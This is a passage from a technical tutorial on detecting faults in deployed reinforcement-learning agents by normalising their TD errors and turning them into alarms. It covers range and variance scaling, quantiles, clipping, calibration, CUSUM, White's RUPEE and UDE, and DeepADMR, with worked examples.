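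Dividing by the reward range therefore makes the sizes of errors comparable but leaves out how often such errors occur in normal operation. Counting standard deviations shows how unusual an error is but not how large it is relative to the rewards. In another task with the same reward range as A but a standard deviation of 0.0001, an error of 0.005 would also be 50 standard deviations, although it is only half a percent of the range. An operator deciding whether to stop a robot would want both numbers.

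### White's robot and other uses of range scaling

White's 2015 thesis has an early example of range scaling in a collection of value functions. Its robot, the Critterbot, had 49 sensors and five basic actions: forward, backward, turn left, turn right and stop. For each sensor and action, White trained a prediction of what the sensor would read over roughly the next half second if the robot kept repeating that action. The resulting 245 predictions were of quantities with different units, such as light, temperature and motor current. To average their errors, White rescaled every sensor to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest readings in the log of the run. All the predictions used a discount factor of 0.8, so their errors also had the same bound, 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

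White then needed a measure of how well each prediction was doing that did not require stopping the robot for tests. The mean of δ would not work, because a critic that is too high in one place and too low in another can have a mean error of zero. The measure White proposed is called RUPEE, for Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate:

RUPEE = √|ĥ · avg(δe)|

The critic here is linear, meaning it multiplies each input feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. The vector e records which features have been active recently, and avg(δe) is a moving average of the error δ multiplied by e. The vector ĥ is a second set of weights, learned to predict the error from the features. If the features can predict the error, they contain information the critic isn't using, and it could still improve by changing its weights.

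If each state has its own feature, the agent follows the policy it is predicting, and e contains only the current state, then ĥ settles at the average error in each state. RUPEE is then the root mean square of those averages, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. With two equally common states whose average errors are +0.3 and −0.3, the mean of δ is 0 but RUPEE is 0.3. Random errors that average to zero within a state contribute nothing to RUPEE in the long run.

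To imitate a sudden change in the world, White multiplied all the learned weights by −1 halfway through the log, which reversed the sign of every prediction. The average RUPEE over the 245 predictions rose sharply, as did the prediction error that White had measured in separate test runs, and the two curves had similar shapes. In simulations of a small chain of states, where White could calculate the true quantity that RUPEE estimates, RUPEE also rose after the same reversal, before relearning had removed the error.

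A change that reverses every prediction at once is easy to detect. If a single sensor had failed and raised one RUPEE value by 0.5, the average of all 245 would have risen by only 0.002, so a monitor that uses the average should also keep the individual values. RUPEE fell again after the change because White's critics were still learning, but it would stay high with a frozen critic.

White explained the choice to scale by range rather than variance. Elsewhere in the thesis, White divided each prediction's squared error by the variance of the outcome it was predicting, which gives the share of the variance left unexplained. This requires test runs to measure the outcomes, and RUPEE has no equivalent of these runs. It also fails when the outcome never varies, so White had to leave out several predictions, such as those about one motor's current.

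In a larger experiment with 2,500 predictions, White did not rescale the sensors, and cautioned that averaging the results was not entirely appropriate because the predictions had different ranges and time scales. Rescaling would have solved only part of this problem, because the discount factors ran from 0 to 0.95. Even with every sensor between 0 and 1, the largest possible error would have ranged from 1 to 20 across predictions.

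Most later uses of range scaling apply it to an agent's total score. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) subtracts a task's minimum return and divides by the difference between its maximum and minimum. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets zero at a random policy's score and the top of the scale at an expert's, because a return of 50 may be excellent in one task and poor in another.

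Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, scale rewards during training using a range measured from the agent's returns. Their agent learns many tasks at once, and they note that tasks with higher rewards produce higher TD errors and so dominate the learning. At the end of each episode, they calculate the return from every state in it and keep the largest absolute return the task has produced so far. They divide that task's rewards by this number, with a small correction for a bonus that encourages exploration. In the corridor, the largest return is 10, so this method would give the halved reward an error of −0.5, whereas the theoretical bound gives −0.05. However, they report that normalising rewards only partly removed the differences between tasks, and they also changed the training loss. That fits the example of tasks A and B, which have equal ranges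 but very different typical errors.

*HeiSD* (2026) comes closer to a monitor because it uses scaled numbers to make decisions while a robot is running. It speeds up a robot control model by switching between two ways of drafting its next actions, and it rescales the indicators used to choose between them to between 0 and 1 so that fixed thresholds work across sets of tasks. None of these works detects faults by dividing a deployed agent's TD error by its reward range, so the case for doing so is based on the arithmetic above rather than practical use.

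### Dividing by the usual spread

Dividing an error by a standard deviation, as in the last row of the table, is the common way to measure how unusual it is. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) does this during training, using a running estimate of the standard deviation of recent TD errors. White's Unexpected Demon Error, the detector for critics that keep learning, also divides by a standard deviation.

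A running estimate has a serious drawback for a monitor because it adapts to the fault. Suppose errors of ±1 are normal and a broken sensor then produces errors of ±10. These errors start at 10 standard deviations but shrink to 1 as the running estimate grows. The team should instead calculate the standard deviation once from *nominal data*, records of the agent running under normal conditions, and keep it fixed.

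A running scale can even put a ceiling on the score. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, normalise a critic's training targets with a running mean and standard deviation, where each new number has weight β. They update both before normalising the new number, and they prove that the result can then never exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. To see why, suppose all earlier numbers were 0 and the new one is Y. The mean becomes βY and the variance β(1 − β)Y², so the normalised number is

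(1 − β)Y / (Y√(β(1 − β))) = √((1 − β)/β)

Y cancels out, so a reward of a million gets the same score as a reward of one. This helps in training because a single huge value can't wreck the network. The same mathematics applies to TD errors, where it is a problem for monitoring. With β = 0.1, the score can't exceed 3, so an alarm set at four standard deviations could never fire.

A very small standard deviation causes the opposite problem. In the corridor, every normal error is zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the division fails. A nearly perfect critic can have a standard deviation so small that dividing by it makes rounding errors look serious. Schaul and colleagues call this *noise amplification* and give it as a main reason for not scaling by the errors themselves. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* limits the effect by never dividing by less than 0.01. This minimum is in units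 of reward, so it would be too small for task B, where rewards run into the hundreds. Setting the minimum as a fraction of the reward range avoids this. For example, 1% would be 0.01 in task A and 2 in task B.

The standard deviation also has to be calculated separately for each task. If a team pooled equal numbers of errors from tasks A and B, the combined standard deviation would be about 71, and the error of 0.5 in A would be less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* describes a similar problem in training, where normalising over all tasks together can make even the good actions in a low-scoring task look bad. *GoLongRL* (2026), on language models, finds that pooling across prompts is also a problem within a single task, because the pooled variance mixes the variation among answers to one prompt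 with differences in difficulty between prompts. It therefore measures the variance within each prompt and averages those variances. For a delivery robot, the equivalent is to measure the variance of the errors on each route and average those variances.

### A separate spread for each state

Even on one route, errors are noisier in some places than in others. Suppose a robot spends half its time on carpet, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half on ice, where the standard deviation is 5. The standard deviation over both is about 3.5. An error of −2 on the carpet looks harmless at 0.6 times the overall standard deviation, but it is 20 times the standard deviation for carpet.

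A second learned function can estimate the spread of the TD error in each state. Sherstan and colleagues' 2018 method, introduced in the previous section, trains this function like an ordinary value function, but uses the first value function's squared TD error as the reward and γ²λ² as the discount factor, where λ sets how far the predicted return relies on real rewards. At λ = 0, the discount is zero, so the second function predicts only the expected squared error of the next step, E[δ² | s]. The monitor can then divide each error by the square root of this prediction. Ordinary regression on nominal data would give the same result in this case, because no later steps are involved. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) describes the same recursion among its methods for estimating the variance of a return.

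Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, had earlier proposed predicting the squared error as a measure of an agent's confidence. In their example, a robot moves around a grid of nine squares and predicts the colour of the wall in each direction. The upper wall keeps changing colour. Even after many visits to the upper left corner, the robot's predicted error there stays high for the upper wall, while it becomes low for the left wall. A monitor with this information would ignore a surprise at the upper wall but respond to the same surprise at the left wall.

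The method's weakness is that E[δ² | s] includes the critic's mistakes as well as randomness, because it equals the variance of the error plus the square of its mean. If a critic is always wrong by 3 in some state, the predicted spread there is at least 3, so the monitor becomes less sensitive in the states where the critic is worst. Subtracting each state's average nominal error before squaring would correct this. When Sherstan and colleagues deliberately added errors to the values in their 2018 tests, the variance estimates tended to be too high.

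Those tests also used only small problems in which every state had its own entry in a table. A robot with a camera never sees the same image twice, so a neural network has to generalise from similar states. *Predictive PER* (2020) gives some evidence that this can work. It trained a network to predict TD errors in 58 Atari games, and the average prediction closely followed the average error, with small biases. But matching the average is easier than being right in each state, and in an unfamiliar state the predicted spread may be as unreliable as the value estimate. A single spread for the whole task ignores differences between states, but it doesn't change when the input is unfamiliar.

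### Scaling by rewards and returns

Schaul and colleagues wanted a scale that does not depend on how good the critic is. They divide δ by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²]

R is the reward on a step and G is the return from that step onwards. The discount factor varies because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. If it is a constant γ on every other step and episodes last T steps, its variance is γ²(T − 1)/T².

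The formula comes from the variance of the TD error early in training, when the critic has learned little. The derivation assumes that the reward, the value and the change in value are roughly independent, replaces the unknown values with returns of similar size, and drops the smaller terms. The resulting formula accounts for features that simpler scales leave out. The standard deviation of the rewards doesn't reflect the discount factor or any constant added to every reward. The standard deviation of the returns ignores their order, so a return that rises smoothly gets the same scale as one that jumps up and down, although the jumps cause much larger errors.

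In the corridor, the rewards 0, 0 and 10 have a variance of 22.2, and the discounts 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have a variance of 0.18. The returns 8.1, 9 and 10 have a mean square of 82.2. So σ² = 22.2 + 0.18 × 82.2 = 37.0, and σ is about 6.1. Halving the final reward produces an error of −5, which scales to −5/6.1 = −0.82. The error could not be scaled by the standard deviation of the nominal errors, because that is zero.

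In the tests on 57 Atari games, this scaling brought the training losses into a narrow range. It made little difference to the scores of an agent with one value function, but greatly improved an agent that learned ten value functions with different discounts and rewards in one network. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) later used the same scaling to help stabilise an agent that learns from each step as it happens.

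For a monitor, this is a more refined measure of error size than the reward range, and it helps compare two critics on the same task because both get the same σ. It doesn't measure how unusual an error is. No normal run of the corridor ever produces a score of −0.82, even though that score sounds ordinary. The formula describes the errors of an untrained critic, and a deployed critic's errors should be much smaller.

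### Ranking errors against nominal data

A standard deviation measures rarity well only if the shape of the distribution is known. If the error in task A is zero on almost every step, but a random event makes it +0.5 or −0.5 once in 2,500 steps, the variance is 0.25/2,500 = 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01, as in the table. An error of 0.5 is still 50 standard deviations, which would practically never happen under the bell-shaped normal distribution, but at ten steps a second it happens about every four minutes in routine operation.

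Quantiles avoid this problem. The team sorts the errors from nominal data, and the monitor finds where each new error would fall in the list. If a new error is lower than all but 5 of 10,000 nominal errors, it is in the lowest 0.05%. That rank means the same thing in every task, whatever the units or the shape of the distribution. Large negative and large positive errors need separate rankings, because the two sides often differ and results worse than predicted usually matter more than results better than predicted.

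When errors are ranked against 10,000 nominal errors, any error below the lowest nominal one gets the same rank, whether it is slightly lower or a thousand times lower. It makes sense to record the range-normalised error as well, because it preserves this difference in size. Successive steps also tend to be similar, so 10,000 steps from one afternoon cover fewer situations than 10,000 spread over a month.

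Some methods divide by a scale based on quantiles. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) divides rewards by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, because percentiles are less sensitive to outliers than a mean and standard deviation. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe choosing the scale so that a given share of the values, such as 99%, falls between −1 and 1. For normally distributed errors, this means dividing by about 2.6 standard deviations. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Loss Function Weighted by Temporal Difference Error* (2022) uses the median error alongside the mean to set the centre of the scale, because the mean represents typical errors poorly when there are many outliers.

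### Unknown ranges and outliers

When a program computes the reward, the team can read the reward's limits from the code. A reward based on sales, energy use or human ratings may have no known limits. White took the limits from a finished log, but a live monitor doesn't have the readings still to come. It can instead take the limits from nominal data and keep them fixed. A later reward outside those limits may then give an unusually large normalised error, which is the desired result.

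Letting the range grow with each new extreme would hide such an event. Schaul and colleagues say that in training, the scale must include a reward much larger than all earlier ones before the agent learns from it, because the update could otherwise be enormous. A monitor should instead score the new reward on the old scale first, and the team should extend the scale only after finding that the reward was genuine.

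One outlier in the nominal data can still make the range far too wide. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter has six digits and resets when it reaches a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. If that happens once while a team is recording nominal data, the range grows to more than a million, and an error of 500 is scaled to less than 0.0005. Schaul and colleagues found that these resets also caused problems for Pop-Art, the adaptive method of van Hasselt and colleagues. Its scale follows recent data closely, so it jumped after a reset, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed.

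*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) sets the top of its scale at the 95th percentile of the returns from all its training runs, rather than the maximum, to reduce the influence of outliers. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, both are 500, so the choice makes no difference. In the walking task Walker2d, the 95th percentile is 4,465 and the maximum is 8,798, so dividing by the maximum would roughly halve every score. The paper's confidence intervals for the maximum are also wide in several tasks, so a scale based on the maximum could have been noticeably different with another set of runs.

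Percentiles of single-step rewards can fail to give a usable scale when rewards are rare. If a robot receives 10 at the end of a 500-step episode and 0 otherwise, the 5th and 95th percentiles are both 0, so the gap between them is also 0. In such a task, the percentiles should come from returns, or from the nominal errors if those vary enough.

A fixed scale for each task suits a monitor, provided that someone measures the scale again whenever the agent is deliberately given a new task or reward. *ARROW* (2026), which trains one agent on several Atari games in turn, sets a reward scale for each game in advance, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing, partly because fixed scales keep results easy to interpret. The automatic non-linear rescaling it tried also made performance on single games worse.

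### Clipping can hide a faulty reward

Developers often deal with extreme numbers by *clipping* them, which means replacing any value beyond an upper or lower limit with that limit. The Atari agent DQN clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* clipped both rewards and TD errors to the same range. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but DQN receives a reward of 1. Their agent trained without clipping learned to hunt ghosts, while the one trained with clipping valued a ghost no more than a pellet.

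A monitor that uses clipped rewards can miss a fault. Suppose the corridor robot was trained with its final reward of 10 clipped to 1, so the critic predicts 1 at position C. If a fault halves the real reward to 5, the clipped reward is still 1, and the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A broken sensor that returned 10,000 would also give zero error.

Switching off clipping only in the monitor would make every normal run end with an error of +9, because the critic learned to predict clipped rewards. This is the same kind of mismatch as the one between reward units in the previous section. The team can either train another critic on the original rewards or keep the clipped error and check the original rewards separately. The separate check can simply compare each reward with its known limits and with the usual rewards at that point in the task, which would catch both the 5 and the 10,000.

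Clipping the normalised error does less damage, but it still discards information. *HeiSD* caps its indicators at 1, which is reasonable when they are only compared with a threshold below 1. A monitor that adds up capped errors over time, however, can't distinguish an error slightly above the cap from one a thousand times the cap. If the aim is only to fit a plot on the screen, a function that compresses large numbers works better. The one that Schaul and colleagues tested for scaling values in training replaces x with √(|x| + 1) − 1 and keeps the original sign. An error of 100 becomes about 9 and an error of 10,000 becomes about 99, so the larger error still looks larger. The log should keep the original errors and rewards, since nobody can recover them from the clipped ones.

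## Turning a stream of errors into an alarm

Most of a deployed agent's steps are normal, so even a low false-alarm rate per step produces many false alarms. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps a day. If each normal step has a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, the alarm will go off about 864 times on a day when nothing has changed. If the environment changes once a week, there will be about 6,000 false alarms for each real change. Limiting false alarms to one a day requires a rate of about one in 864,000 steps.

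The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. With one false alarm a day and one real fault a week, one alarm in eight is real. Stopping the robot at every alarm is worthwhile only if catching a real fault prevents more than seven times the loss caused by a needless stop. *RESCUE* (2026) applied this kind of test to monitors for robot control models, in 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors met the usual criteria for detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts, but there was no evidence in any combination that acting on the alarms led to smaller losses than never intervening. A different response to the same alarm could improve the outcome, but not by enough to make a monitor beneficial overall.

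### Calibrating on normal runs

To set the threshold, a team runs the monitor on nominal data and picks the level that gives an acceptable number of alarms. The data should be held out from both training the critic and estimating the usual spread of the errors. A critic's errors tend to be smaller on its training data, so a threshold based on that data would be too low.

If the agent works in episodes, the team can set the threshold at the highest score seen in any of n normal calibration runs. A new normal run is as likely as each of the others to have the highest score, so its chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 10% per run therefore requires nine calibration runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99. With five runs, the lowest possible rate is about 17%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) monitors robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images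 and instructions into movements. It had only five calibration runs on a real robot, so it aimed for a rate of 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for that robot.

This method is a simple form of *conformal prediction*. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose threshold changes during the episode. A new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1 − α, where α is the team's chosen false-alarm rate. A changing threshold suits an agent whose errors are noisier in some phases, such as when a robot grasps an object. However, if a run is slower than usual, the monitor compares the errors during the grasp with the threshold for a later phase.

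These guarantees hold only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. In simulation, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* found false-alarm rates of 8% to 9% across its ordinary sets of tasks, but 19% to 37% when the drift was compound and failures became frequent.

Using the largest normal score as a threshold also makes a monitor slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. With this kind of threshold, the detector that best ranked faulty steps above normal ones took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after each fault began. With more calibration runs, a team can choose a lower threshold. For example, with 99 runs, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of their maximum scores gives a false-alarm rate of 10% per run.

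An agent that works continuously has no separate runs, so the team has to count alarms per day. If the monitor raises no alarm in T days of normal operation, its false-alarm rate is below 3/T per day with 95% confidence, because a monitor with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of raising no alarm in that time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Thirty days without an alarm therefore indicate a rate of at most one false alarm every ten days. At ten steps a second, a log of 10,000 steps covers 17 minutes, which is far too short to test for a rate of one false alarm a day.

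### One direction or both

A one-sided alarm fires only when a step goes worse than expected, which is enough to detect the slow bridge from the first section. A two-sided alarm also fires when a step goes much better than expected, which can be a sign of a faulty reward. For example, a delivery robot might find a way to trigger its drop-off sensor without delivering a parcel.

If the errors are normally distributed, monitoring both directions reduces sensitivity only slightly. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations for a one-sided alarm and 3.29 for a two-sided alarm. Real errors are often skewed, so a separate threshold for each direction is better. Separate thresholds also let the team choose a different false-alarm rate for each direction. If better-than-expected outcomes rarely need action, the team might allow one false alarm a day for negative errors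 and one a week for positive errors.

### Averaging costs time

A lasting change may shift the errors by less than their usual spread, so few single errors look unusual. Averaging helps because the random variation partly cancels while the shift remains. The average of n uncorrelated errors has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single error.

The table shows how long a monitor takes to detect a shift if it averages errors in separate blocks. Shifts are in standard deviations of a single error. Each threshold gives one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, and that the shift occurs at the start of a block.

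| Block length | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 520 steps | 55 steps | 1.2 steps |
| 10 steps | 220 steps | 13 steps | 10 steps |
| 100 steps | 131 steps | 100 steps | 100 steps |

No block length is best for every change. Long blocks detect small shifts sooner but delay the alarm for large ones. A monitor can use two lengths at once, but it then raises the false alarms of both.

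Correlation between errors makes the averages noisier than this calculation assumes. As shown earlier, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair nearly doubles the variance of a sum of ten errors. The ten-step threshold in the table would then give a false alarm in 4.6% of blocks instead of 1%. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) found a severe case in forecasting models with dependent errors, where one monitoring rule raised alarms on 26 of 45 runs in which nothing had changed, and another on all 45. The team should therefore set the threshold from averages measured on nominal data, not from the spread of single errors.

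Another simple rule is to wait for several unusual steps in a row. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for a fixed number of frames, three in one example, so a single noisy frame cannot trigger it. Under the same assumptions as in the table, three steps in a row above 1.28 standard deviations occur about once per 1,100 normal steps. After a shift of one standard deviation, the first such run is complete after 26 steps on average. This rule detects the shift faster than a single-step threshold but slower than averaging ten errors.

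An alarm can also require two different signals to agree. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts a failure only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. This gave far fewer false alarms than accepting either signal alone and still predicted 91% of failures.

Smoothing can cause trouble if the test that follows doesn't allow for it. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored the returns of two agents that were learning to cooperate. One sees which colour is the goal and sends a message, and the other moves towards the landmark it thinks the message means. After 20,000 episodes, the experimenters changed the reward so that the right landmark was now the one farthest from the original goal. A statistical test compared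 the latest ten values with earlier ones, using one of three signals:

| Signal | Average delay | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 episodes, in the one run of three that detected it | 0 |
| Average of the last 8 returns | 104 episodes | 298 |
| Variability of that average | 251 episodes | 11 |

The test's settings help explain the pattern. It fired only if two distribution curves differed by more than √(−ln(0.0002)/10) = 0.92, where 1 means the two sets of values don't overlap. Sets of noisy raw returns almost always overlap, but sets of eight-return averages overlap much less. Consecutive averages share seven returns, so ten in a row tend to stay close together and drift as a group. The agents were also still learning, so some of the "false" alarms may reflect real changes in their behaviour.

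### CUSUM

Block averages require choosing a block length in advance. CUSUM, a running sum that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does not. First, the monitor converts each TD error into a deviation z = (m − δ)/σ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the nominal errors. A positive z means that the step went worse than usual. The monitor then updates its sum g:

g = max(0, g + z − k)

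The detector raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h. The constant k is called the slack. On normal steps z averages zero, so g falls by k per step on average and soon returns to zero. Taking the maximum with zero keeps g from becoming negative. Otherwise, a month of good luck could cancel the evidence of a later fault.

The table compares a single outlier of four standard deviations with a lasting shift of one standard deviation, using k = 0.5 and h = 5. Neither case includes random noise.

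| Step | g after one outlier (z = 4, then 0) | g during a lasting shift (z = 1 every step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 (alarm) |

The outlier doesn't raise an alarm, and its effect is gone after eight steps. The shift is a quarter as large but raises an alarm at the tenth step. A second outlier of the same size within five steps of the first would also raise an alarm.

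Noise makes the delay vary. For normally distributed, uncorrelated deviations, a standard approximation for the average number of steps until an alarm is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the mean of z minus k, and b = h + 1.166. After the shift, Δ = 0.5 and the formula gives 10.3 steps, close to the table. In normal operation, Δ = −0.5 and it gives 938 steps. At ten steps a second, that is a false alarm every 94 seconds, or about 920 a day. These common textbook settings are therefore no better for this agent than the 0.1% threshold.

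Reducing false alarms adds little delay. Raising h to 11.8 reduces them to one a day, and the shift then takes 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds, to detect. A threshold on single errors would have to be 4.7 standard deviations to give the same false-alarm rate, and it would take about 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, to detect the shift.

The slack should be about half the size of the shift that the team wants to detect. The reason is clearest in the general form of CUSUM, which *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies to errors in predicting how traffic will move. It adds up the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the new error is after the change, divided by how probable it is before. If z has a standard deviation of 1 throughout and its mean rises from 0 to μ, this logarithm is

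z²/2 − (z − μ)²/2 = μ(z − μ/2)

Dividing by μ leaves z − μ/2, so k = μ/2. The paper describes the method as an optimal balance between false alarms and delay, but the optimality requires knowing both distributions. A team usually has data on normal operation but not on a fault that hasn't happened yet, so it has to set μ to the smallest shift worth detecting.

Both settings below give one false alarm a day, according to the same approximation.

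| Slack and threshold | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 11.8 | about 2,200 steps | 24 steps |
| k = 0.15, h = 34 | about 210 steps | 41 steps |

The lower slack finds the small shift ten times sooner and takes less than two seconds longer to find the large one.

These figures assume normally distributed errors, and real TD errors can be far from normal. In the slot machine from the first section, where the best arm wins nine times in ten, a win gives an error of +0.2 and a loss gives −1.8. The standard deviation is 0.6, so a loss has z = 3 and adds 2.5 to the sum when k = 0.5. Two losses in a row bring g to 5, which happens about once every 110 pulls even if the odds never change. With h = 5, false alarms are therefore at least eight times as frequent as the formula predicts. The team should run the complete CUSUM on held-out nominal data and choose h from the result.

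A rare but normal event can also trigger the alarm by itself. In the previous section's Task A, such an event produces an error of 50 standard deviations about every four minutes. Capping z at 4 prevents any single step from raising an alarm, but a disaster then adds no more to the sum than an ordinary outlier does. The monitor therefore needs a separate limit for single errors that are dangerous on their own, such as a loss of half the reward range.

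The designer must also decide what the monitor does after an alarm. If it resets g to zero and the change persists, it will raise a new alarm every few seconds. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva counted an average of 286 repeat alarms after the first correct detection for the test on averaged returns, and 11 for the test on variability. An operator needs only one alarm per event, so the monitor should keep the alarm on until someone clears it.

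In *OOD-RL-Bench*, CUSUM did poorly even on lasting changes, which it should detect well. Across all nine types of fault, it ranked faulty steps above normal ones no better than chance. Its scores also tended to rise late in normal episodes, which suggests that one reference mean doesn't fit every phase of a landing. The benchmark did not test CUSUM on TD errors, but their mean can also differ between phases if the critic is imperfect. Subtracting each phase's mean nominal error would reduce this problem.

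### White's Unexpected Demon Error

Researchers have tested few complete alarm rules on TD errors. One is the Unexpected Demon Error (UDE), the detector that White built for critics that keep learning ("demon" is the thesis's word for a learned prediction):

UDE = | avg(δ) / (√var(δ) + ε) |

Here avg(δ) is the moving average, var(δ) the long-run variance, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the absolute value, an improvement and a deterioration of the same size give the same score.

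On each step, the moving average moves a fraction β of the way towards the newest error. If β is 0.01, a single error of ten standard deviations raises the UDE by 0.1, while a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises it to 0.2 after 23 steps, ignoring noise. In White's simulation with random errors, one extreme value had little lasting effect, but a sustained disturbance kept the UDE high.

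The first robot example uses recorded data from the Critterbot, the 49-sensor robot from the previous section. It had been driving around its pen for more than an hour, learning to predict a light sensor's reading over about the next eight seconds. The reading normally fell after the robot passed a lamp, but this time the robot stalled in front of the lamp and the sensor stayed at its maximum. The UDE, which had been low, rose sharply and fell only as the prediction adapted.

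The second example is the live test with a five-pound load, described earlier, on a small robot, the iRobot Create. The robot followed a fixed routine for about four to six minutes, and then the UDE began to influence its behaviour. If either UDE was above 0.2, the robot performed the movement belonging to the higher one for 120 steps (3.6 seconds), unless it bumped into something. The movement was driving forward for the bump prediction and turning on the spot for battery current. If neither UDE was above 0.2, the robot chose between the two movements at random.

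About two minutes later, White paused the robot and added the load. Only the UDE for battery current reacted, which makes sense because the load increased the current but was too light to stop the robot from reaching its normal speed. The second spike came when the current reading entered a range where the prediction was still wrong.

White found the threshold of 0.2 by trial and error and said that it suited this robot and these predictions. It can't be copied to another monitor without checking β, which affects how often normal steps exceed the threshold. For uncorrelated errors, the moving average has a standard deviation √(β/(2 − β)) times that of a single error. With β = 0.01, this factor is 0.07, and a normally distributed UDE exceeds 0.2 on about 0.5% of normal steps. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.23, and the UDE exceeds 0.2 on 38% of normal steps. In *Parameter Screening for Curious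 Reinforcement Learner Motivated by Unexpected Error*, Ady and Pilarski later tested the effects of eight settings, including β, in a curiosity-driven agent.

The experiments show that the UDE can respond to a real physical change and point to the prediction it affects, but not how reliable it is as an alarm. White repeated the load test several times with different lighting and camera positions but plotted only one run, and reported neither a false-alarm rate nor an average delay. White also didn't compare the UDE with a simple limit on battery current, which might have detected the load just as well. The missing false-alarm rate mattered little for White's purpose, since a false alarm only made the robot turn for a few unnecessary seconds, but it is essential for a monitor that stops a machine.

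The UDE also misses a fault that makes errors larger in both directions, because their average can stay near zero.

### DeepADMR

DeepADMR, the 2023 monitor for a policy that routes packets between moving radios, can detect such a change in spread. It first measures how far each new error is from errors seen in normal operation and then adds up the evidence with a rule similar to CUSUM. Yahja and colleagues describe these steps:

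1. Before deployment, record the TD errors of normal runs.
2. For each recorded error, measure the distance to its nearest neighbours among the other recorded errors.
3. During operation, measure the same kind of distance from each new error to the recorded ones.
4. Find the tail probability p, which is the share of the recorded distances that are at least as large as the new one.
5. Compute the score log(α/p), where α is a level the user has chosen.
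6. Update the sum g = max(0, g + log(α/p)), and raise an alarm when it reaches h.

If α is 0.05, an ordinary error with p = 0.5 scores log(0.1) = −2.3 and reduces the sum, while an unusual error with p = 0.005 scores log(10) = +2.3 and increases it. The paper's wording could also mean that only unusual errors update the sum. In that case the sum could never fall, and every normal run would raise an alarm if it lasted long enough. Taking the maximum with zero makes sense only if ordinary errors also update the sum.

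The method doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed or that they average zero. In the previous section's Task B, every error is either +100 or −100. An error of 0 would be exactly average but unlike any seen before. DeepADMR would give it a distance of 100 and treat it as highly unusual, whereas a monitor that looks only for extreme values would miss it.

A drawback is that the distance doesn't show whether a step went better or worse than usual. For the same reason, the alarms aren't affected by the sign of the error, which Yahja and colleagues define one way when describing training and the opposite way in the monitor.

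The choice of α matters much more because it acts as the slack in CUSUM. On normal steps, −log p averages 1, so the score averages log α + 1, which is −2.0 for α = 0.05. If the nominal errors are normally distributed and then shift by one standard deviation, −log p rises to about 1.7 on average. The average score is still −1.3, so the sum keeps returning to zero, and only an unlikely run of large errors triggers an alarm. Ordinary CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects the same shift in about ten steps. A shift of two standard deviations raises the average of −log p to 3.5, so DeepADMR's sum grows. A higher α, such as 0.25, would also make the sum grow after the smaller shift, but would increase false alarms unless the team also raised h.

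If a new error is farther away than every recorded one, its tail probability p is 0 and its score is infinite, so a single outlier raises an alarm that was meant to require persistent evidence. The usual remedy is to count the new error as one of the recorded ones, so that p is never less than 1/(n + 1) for n recorded errors. With 10,000 recorded errors and α = 0.05, the score for one error is then at most 6.2, and a threshold of 10 would require at least two such outliers.

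Yahja and colleagues trained the routing policy on simulated networks of 12 radios without interference, varying the radios' speed, the size of the area and the amount of traffic. They then tested the monitor with the jammer described earlier and, separately, with a network of 50 radios. In both cases the errors departed persistently from normal and the sum grew.

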